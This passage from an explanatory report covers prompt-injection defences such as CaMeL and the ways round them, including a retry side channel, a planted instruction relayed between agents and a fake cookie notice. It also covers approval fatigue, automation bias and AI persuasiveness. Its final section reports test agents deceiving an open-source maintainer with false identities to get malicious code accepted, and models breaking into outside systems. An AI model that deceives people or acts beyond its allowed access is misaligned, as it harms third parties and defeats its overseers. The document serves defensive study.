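OpenAI reached a similar conclusion two weeks later. It wrote that prompt injection, like scams aimed at people, is "unlikely to ever be fully 'solved'", and that it hoped to make attacks steadily harder and more expensive. Both statements date from December 2025, before the best results in the table. Those results weaken any claim that training can't help much, but they don't refute the claim that some attack will always get through, because a test covers only the attacks that somebody thought of.

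The harm from a small failure rate depends on what the agent can do. If it can only write summaries, an attack that works 2% of the time will occasionally put unrelated text, such as a recipe, in a summary. If it can send money, an attacker who finds one text that works can use it on every customer with the same agent. Willison (2025), in *CaMeL offers a promising new direction for mitigating prompt injection attacks*, therefore calls stopping 99% of attacks a failing grade in security.

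### Separating the plan from the reading

Other researchers have tried to limit what an agent can do after an injection succeeds. One simple rule, which David C takes from an online discussion, is that an agent reading a stranger's text should have only the powers its owner would give that stranger. An assistant would then have no access to private files while reading the public's emails. Eleven researchers from universities and companies proposed several designs of this kind in June 2025. Willison (2025) explains in *Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections* that they deliberately gave up on building agents that can take on any task.

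The best-known design is CaMeL, which researchers at Google DeepMind and ETH Zurich published in 2025. It builds on Willison's earlier idea of using one model to plan and another to read. For example, a user might ask the agent to find Bob's address in the latest email and send him a reminder about a meeting.

1. The planning model sees the request but not the email. It writes a short program that fetches the email, gets the address and sends the reminder.
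2. The reading model sees the email and extracts an address. It has no tools, so it can't send anything.
3. A piece of ordinary software, the interpreter, runs the program. It labels each value with its source and with the people who may read it. The address came from the email, so the interpreter labels it as untrusted.
4. Before each action, the interpreter checks the labels against fixed rules. One rule might allow email only to addresses that the user already trusts. If Bob's address isn't one of them, the interpreter blocks the email or asks the user.

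The first two steps protect the plan. If u is the user's request and d is everything the agent reads from outside, then the plan is a function of u alone:

plan = f(u).

Text in d can affect which planned branches the interpreter follows, but it cannot add a step. The last two steps are necessary because an attacker could change a value in the plan without changing its steps, for instance by planting a false address for Bob.

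The reading model writes the worker's summary, so the newsletter's author could still get a recipe into it. In *Operationalizing CaMeL*, Tallam and Miller (2025) point out that planted text could reach the user this way and deceive her instead, and they suggest checking the agent's answers as well as its actions.

### Gaps in the guarantee

CaMeL's designers did not prove that their interpreter enforces its rules, and *The LLMbda Calculus* (Garby, Gordon and Sands, 2026) shows ways around them. In one, a planted program checks a yes-or-no condition on a secret, such as whether a bank balance is above a certain amount, and the interpreter blocks an action only if the answer is yes. An attacker who can see whether the action was blocked learns the answer. CaMeL's software retries after a failure, so the attacker could repeat the check with a different amount. Twenty answers are enough to work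 out a whole-number balance below a million.

Garby and colleagues wrote their own interpreter and used a proof checker to verify that it tracks labels correctly. In tests on a set of banking tasks, two of 1,296 attacks succeeded. In both, the user had asked the agent to make the payment described in a file, and the attacker had replaced the file's contents. The agent cannot do this task without trusting the file, and no label shows whether an invoice is genuine. CaMeL's designers had also excluded this case from the attacks they claimed to prevent.

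Another gap appears when several agents work together. In *Can CaMeLs Talk?*, Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues (2026) protected three agents separately with CaMeL and asked them to send a colleague a summary of job applicants. One agent read the applicant database, which contained a planted instruction. The coordinating agent passed the text on, and the messaging agent accepted it as part of a request from its superior and emailed the applicants' details to an outsider. Employees make the same mistake when they trust a fraudulent message because a colleague forwarded it.

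As with the two proofs for the Wi-Fi standard, the guarantee for each part held, but it did not extend to the combination. Peters-Gill and colleagues fixed this by making agents keep instructions separate from outside data in what they send one another, much as parameterised queries do. Across five models, attacks succeeded on average 12.9% of the time without CaMeL, 0.2% when CaMeL protected each agent individually and never with the fix. One of the models, GPT-5.5, had resisted all 949 attacks even without CaMeL, which the researchers attribute partly to the limits of the benchmark.

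The design is also poorly suited to agents that operate a computer by looking at its screen, because the planning model isn't allowed to see the screen. Foerster, Blanchard and colleagues (2026), in *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too*, had the planning model write a plan in advance for everything that might appear. These plans had about 40 branches on average, compared with about four for agents that use ordinary software tools. An attacker could still lead the agent to a malicious site by putting a fake cookie notice in an advertisement, because dismissing cookie notices was already part of the plan.

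### The cost in completed tasks

An agent that must plan before it reads can't do some useful jobs, such as working through a to-do list in a file. When Peters-Gill and colleagues used CaMeL without its label rules on a set of professional tasks, CaMeL lowered the share of tasks that agents completed by an average of 21.6 percentage points, but by only 13.4 points with the two strongest models. Foerster and colleagues' screen-operating agents kept at most 57% of the leading models' performance.

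The label rules interfere more with ordinary work. When Garby and colleagues turned them on, CaMeL blocked every attack in the banking tests but completed only 18 of 48 ordinary runs, about half as many as before. *SecureClaw* (2026), which presents a competing design, reports that none of 629 attacks on CaMeL succeeded and that CaMeL completed 29 of 97 ordinary tasks (30%). SecureClaw completed 59, though it did not stop every attack. Tallam and Miller cite an earlier figure of 67% for CaMeL on the same benchmark. The difference may come from the models, the rules or the way SecureClaw's developers connected CaMeL to the test, so the true loss of completed tasks is uncertain, though it is probably large wherever the rules are strict.

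Better planning models should fail fewer tasks because of clumsy plans, but they can't complete tasks that the rules forbid. Garby and colleagues made some of those tasks possible by letting the planning model mark a particular piece of outside data as trustworthy before anyone has read it. Their agent completed roughly twice as many banking tasks as CaMeL did with its rules on, but this permission also made the two successful attacks possible.

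*CaMeLoT* (Nikolaou, Eckhoff and colleagues, 2026) reduces wasted work in a different way, using software that checks the whole plan before the agent starts. For example, the software can reject a plan that would disconnect a computer from the network without approval, and identify the step that the planning model needs to repair.

### Judgement and approval

The basic advantage of both CaMeL and phishing-resistant login is that they don't depend on anyone recognising a lie. CaMeL's interpreter applies its rules even if the reading model follows a planted instruction exactly.

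The login has far smaller drawbacks because it only has to check whether two addresses are identical. An agent has to decide some questions that have no exact test, such as whether a supplier has really changed its bank account. A strict rule blocks genuine changes along with false ones, and a loose rule lets both through.

The usual compromise is to ask the user, which relies on human judgement again, as resetting a lost login at a help desk does. If the agent asks too often, people approve without reading. Willison notes that even Troy Hunt, a well-known security researcher, fell for a phishing email when tired from travelling. Tallam and Miller would let agents read low-risk data without asking, require a quick confirmation for some changes to the user's own files, and save the strictest approval for actions such as payments and outgoing email. People would then have fewer requests to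 check, but Tallam and Miller report no results from trying this with CaMeL.

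## 2023 to 2026: the people who operate and check AI systems

An approval step protects a company only if employees take it seriously and use tools that have one. Many employees use AI services that their employer has not approved. In Verizon's 2026 figures, 45% of employees regularly used AI on company devices, up from 15% a year earlier, and 67% of users did so through non-company accounts.

Verizon also has data from software that detects sensitive files leaving a company. In that data, use of unapproved AI services had become the third most common risky action by well-meaning employees, and its share had quadrupled in a year. Part of the increase occurred because AI use tripled. Employees most often uploaded source code, and 3.2% of the violations involved research or technical documents.

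Most of this data probably stays with the AI provider, but the employer can't check what the provider keeps. If the employer is an AI company, the provider may also be a direct competitor. Nobody deceived these employees, and the software worked as its makers intended. Like the staff who told Adams and Sasse that they wrote their passwords down, the employees may have found the official way of working too awkward. If so, a good approved service would probably help more than a ban.

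### Approval fatigue

A coding agent writes and runs programs for a developer and usually asks permission before doing something risky, such as deleting files. People who get many such requests tend to stop reading them, which security specialists call *approval fatigue*. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* reports that users of the company's coding agent accepted 93% of requests. Anthropic's later *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) gives a figure of 97%.

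Even careful users can have a high approval rate. If one request in a hundred were dangerous, a user who refused only the dangerous ones would still approve 99%. Anthropic therefore ran an experiment with 1,053 paid testers. During a coding session, the researchers replaced the text of one ordinary request with a clearly dangerous command, and 143 testers (13.6%) refused it. The refusal rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more requests.

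Anthropic gave the same commands to an automatic checker, a second AI model that approves or blocks the agent's actions. It sees the user's instructions and the agent's commands but not the agent's explanations, so the agent can't talk it into an approval. It blocked 937 of the commands (89%). If human reviewers each caught 13.6% independently, a company would need about 15 of them to do as well:

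1 − (1 − 0.136)^15 ≈ 89%.

Adding a person to the checker would have helped very little, because the testers caught only six of the 116 commands it let through.

Anthropic sells this product and was about to make the checker its default, so it had an interest in the result. The testers were not working on their own projects and had little to lose. Fatigue may not explain the whole drop during a session, since people who quickly approve everything get through more requests and so account for more of the later ones. The real gap may therefore be smaller than the one between 14% and 89%, but these weaknesses are unlikely to explain all of it. The checker missed 17% of 52 risky actions from real work at Anthropic, a somewhat worse result than in the test. The company still advises people to review high-stakes changes to live systems themselves.

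People did much better in an experiment with fewer requests and plainer descriptions. In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026), 113 people from outside the software industry supervised a simulated assistant for a day of errands. Seven of its 18 actions went beyond what the user had asked for, such as reading private messages or buying a lounge pass. Participants who had to approve or reject each action let 40% of these through. Some may have welcomed the extra help, so not every approval was necessarily a mistake.

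Another group first set general rules for reading private data, spending, sending and deleting, each of which could allow the action, forbid it or make the assistant ask. Participants chose "ask" for 114 of 140 rules, then approved 67% of the unrequested actions that the assistant asked about. They saw about 11 approval requests each instead of 18, so fewer requests alone did not make them more careful. Perhaps setting the rules made them feel the risk was already under control. Yan added some people to this group later without random assignment, which makes the comparison less reliable.

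Experience and knowledge of the risks do not seem to stop developers from approving agents' actions without close review. *From Delegation to Action Approval* (Wu, Wermke and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 203 developers who use coding agents, and 64% said they often approved at least one kind of action without looking closely. So did 61% of those who carefully reviewed most or all of the code that agents wrote. Developers who knew of a security incident or worrying practice involving agents were more likely to approve without close review than those who did not (70% against 43%). The difference remained after adjustment for how much they used agents, but the survey can't show what caused it.

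Many requests also contain too little information for people to judge them. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) analyses 290 reports about agents and users' files. Weak human review contributed to 105 of them. In 80 cases the user had turned on automatic approval, and in 31 the request was uninformative. For example, a request to run a setup script looks routine and doesn't show any harmful instructions inside the script.

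People may pay more attention to larger decisions. Claude Code's users rejected 39% of the agent's proposed plans, compared with 3% of its requests for single actions. They may have rejected a plan only because they preferred another method, but they had to read it to know that. Wu and colleagues similarly found that developers who inspected the exact changes to their code were less likely to approve several of the riskiest kinds of action without scrutiny.

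### Following wrong advice

Someone who checks an AI system's answers, rather than its actions, can fail because of *automation bias*, the tendency to rely too much on automated output and discount evidence against it. In *Thinking-Fast, Slow, and Artificial*, Shaw and Nave tested this in three experiments with 1,372 people. Participants solved reasoning puzzles and could consult a chatbot that had hidden instructions to answer some puzzles correctly and others incorrectly.

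Futurism's *Just Giving Up* reports one experiment with 359 people. When participants consulted a chatbot, they followed its advice 92.7% of the time when it was right and 79.8% when it was wrong, so they could barely tell good advice from bad. PsyPost's *High trust in AI leaves individuals vulnerable to cognitive surrender, study finds* reports that their accuracy fell to about 31% when the advice was wrong, yet access to the chatbot made them more confident.

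These puzzles are a poor model of professional work because they have tempting wrong answers and little depends on them. *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) reviewed nine earlier studies that found automation bias and four that found none. All four had tested specialists on tasks that matched their real work. Even in the studies that found bias, it was much weaker among specialists doing familiar work. An engineer who knows a system well may be a better check on an AI model than the puzzle experiments suggest, at least when the engineer has time to look.

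The effort of correcting a mistake also affects whether people correct it. In an experiment described in the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, 2,784 people reviewed labels that an AI system had suggested, and they were less likely to correct a wrong label when this took extra work. A company can reduce that effort by redesigning the tool, which is easier than changing its users' attitudes.

### How persuasive AI models are

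An AI model could also argue with the person who is supposed to check it, or an attacker could use one to argue with an employee. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) compared AI models with human persuaders in four experiments with 6,923 participants. In the first three, people rated their agreement with a political position from 0 to 100 before and after a text conversation. The table shows how far the human persuaders moved opinions compared with a neutral chat, and how much further AI moved them.

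| Human persuaders | Human effect | AI's lead |
|---|---|---|
| 132 online workers | 4.7 points | 8.2 points |
| 87 top performers in a persuasion tournament | 7.2 points | 5.6 points |
| 56 elite debaters | 8.3 points | 4.6 points |
| 19 professional canvassers | 6.9 points | 5.9 points |

The debaters had chosen the topics, prepared for about eight hours and competed for prizes of up to £1,000. After they practised against the AI that had beaten them, it still led by about four points.

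The advantage seems to come from volume. The AI models wrote 294 words per reply almost instantly, while the debaters took about a minute and a half to write 54. When the researchers limited the AI to human length and speed, it did no better than the coached debaters. A phone call imposes a similar limit, because neither side can usefully talk faster than the other can listen. AI should therefore have less of an advantage on the phone than in email or chat, though the experiments did not include calls.

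Five to ten months later, AI's effect on opinions had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and humans' effect was no longer detectable.

In the fourth experiment, participants could give any part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. Talking to an AI raised the average donation by about 21 pence, compared with about 7 pence for canvassers from a firm that had raised money for the same charity.

*Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions* (Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues, 2026) reports a separate project with 14,779 British adults, in which researchers asked participants to sign real petitions. A conversation with an AI model raised the share who signed by 12.8 percentage points in one experiment and 19.7 in the other. Prompting the model to supply facts about the issue changed opinions most but produced the fewest signatures, although it still raised signing by 16.2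 points. The researchers found no correlation between effects on opinions and effects on signing, but with only 15 conditions in one experiment and eight in the other, they could have missed a moderate one.

*Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues, 2026) tested Google's Gemini 3 Pro with 10,101 people in Britain, the United States and India. The model changed participants' beliefs and behaviour on policy, finance and health, but results differed between topics and countries. How often it used manipulative tactics did not consistently predict how well it succeeded, so a developer who only counts such tactics could misjudge the danger.

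### From changing an opinion to breaking a rule

None of these experiments tested whether AI could persuade employees to break a rule at work. Signing a petition is legal, takes a minute and can't get anyone fired, and most of the people AI persuaded to sign already supported the cause. The researchers also paid participants to take part, whereas an employee can end a suspicious conversation or ask a colleague. The 12.9 points are an average shift on a scale, not the percentage of participants AI won over.

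An attacker often doesn't need to change anyone's opinion. A help desk agent who resets a password for an impostor may still firmly believe in checking callers' identities but think this caller is genuine. The experiments' one finding relevant to such lies is that inaccurate claims were about as persuasive as accurate ones, and that participants were largely unable to tell when a partner was making things up.

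The effect fades, but that offers little protection either, because an attacker may need an employee's cooperation for only a few minutes. The petition results suggest that AI is good at getting people to act on something they already favour. That could matter for an employee who likes to help or has a grievance. In the experiment with week-long chats, people did what an AI partner asked more often than what a human partner asked. That is closer to an attack, but those requests did not break an employer's rules. A direct test would have AI and human callers try to persuade employees to skip a real security check, with the company's consent.

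### The maintainer who refused

In July 2026 an AI agent used false identities to press the maintainer of a public software project to accept malicious code, although nobody had told it to deceive anyone. The maintainer refused. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) was testing how well models could carry out cyberattacks on a simulated network. AISI's *Incident Report* (2026) covers 122 test runs with seven models. In 10 of the runs, agents took a total of 19 unsanctioned actions on the real internet. The attempt on the software project was the most serious case, and AISI has found no real-world harm.

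AISI made this more likely by deliberately giving the agents open internet access and turning off the developers' filters against cyber misuse. In some runs, faulty instructions also led an agent to believe the task had no permitted solution, but agents misbehaved in some runs with correct instructions as well. AISI does not yet know to what extent the agent understood that it was dealing with real people. Willison (2026), in *Incident Report*, called the attacks on real targets "entirely unsurprising" under these conditions.

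Ten runs in 122 is therefore not an estimate of how often agents would do this in ordinary use. The runs were also not independent, because some agents reused accounts that an earlier one had left behind. The incident does show that a model can resort to deceiving people to complete a technical task.

AISI acknowledged that some of the agents' attempts nearly succeeded, and that the defence had depended on "human vigilance rather than a technical barrier". The maintainer had advantages that Anthropic's testers lacked. The code came from a stranger and concerned the maintainer's own project, and another user publicly warned that it was malicious. A maintainer with hundreds of AI-written contributions to review would be much more like the testers after their fiftieth request.

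OpenAI and Anthropic reported in July that their models had entered outside organisations' systems during testing. According to Axios' *Anthropic's models compromised real-world systems during testing*, OpenAI's models had used a zero-day vulnerability to reach the internet, while Anthropic's had internet access because of a misunderstanding with a testing partner.

People were slow to notice these intrusions. OpenAI took at least a week to realise that its own models were responsible, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations*. Two of the three organisations that Anthropic's models had entered said they had not detected the intrusion (Chan, 2026, *Anthropic says its AI models hacked 3 organizations during testing*). AISI contained its own incident within an hour of discovering it, but the agents had already been active for three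 days, since 25 July. It is now adding monitoring that can block an agent's actions during a test, and testers will have to justify internet access each time instead of granting it by default.
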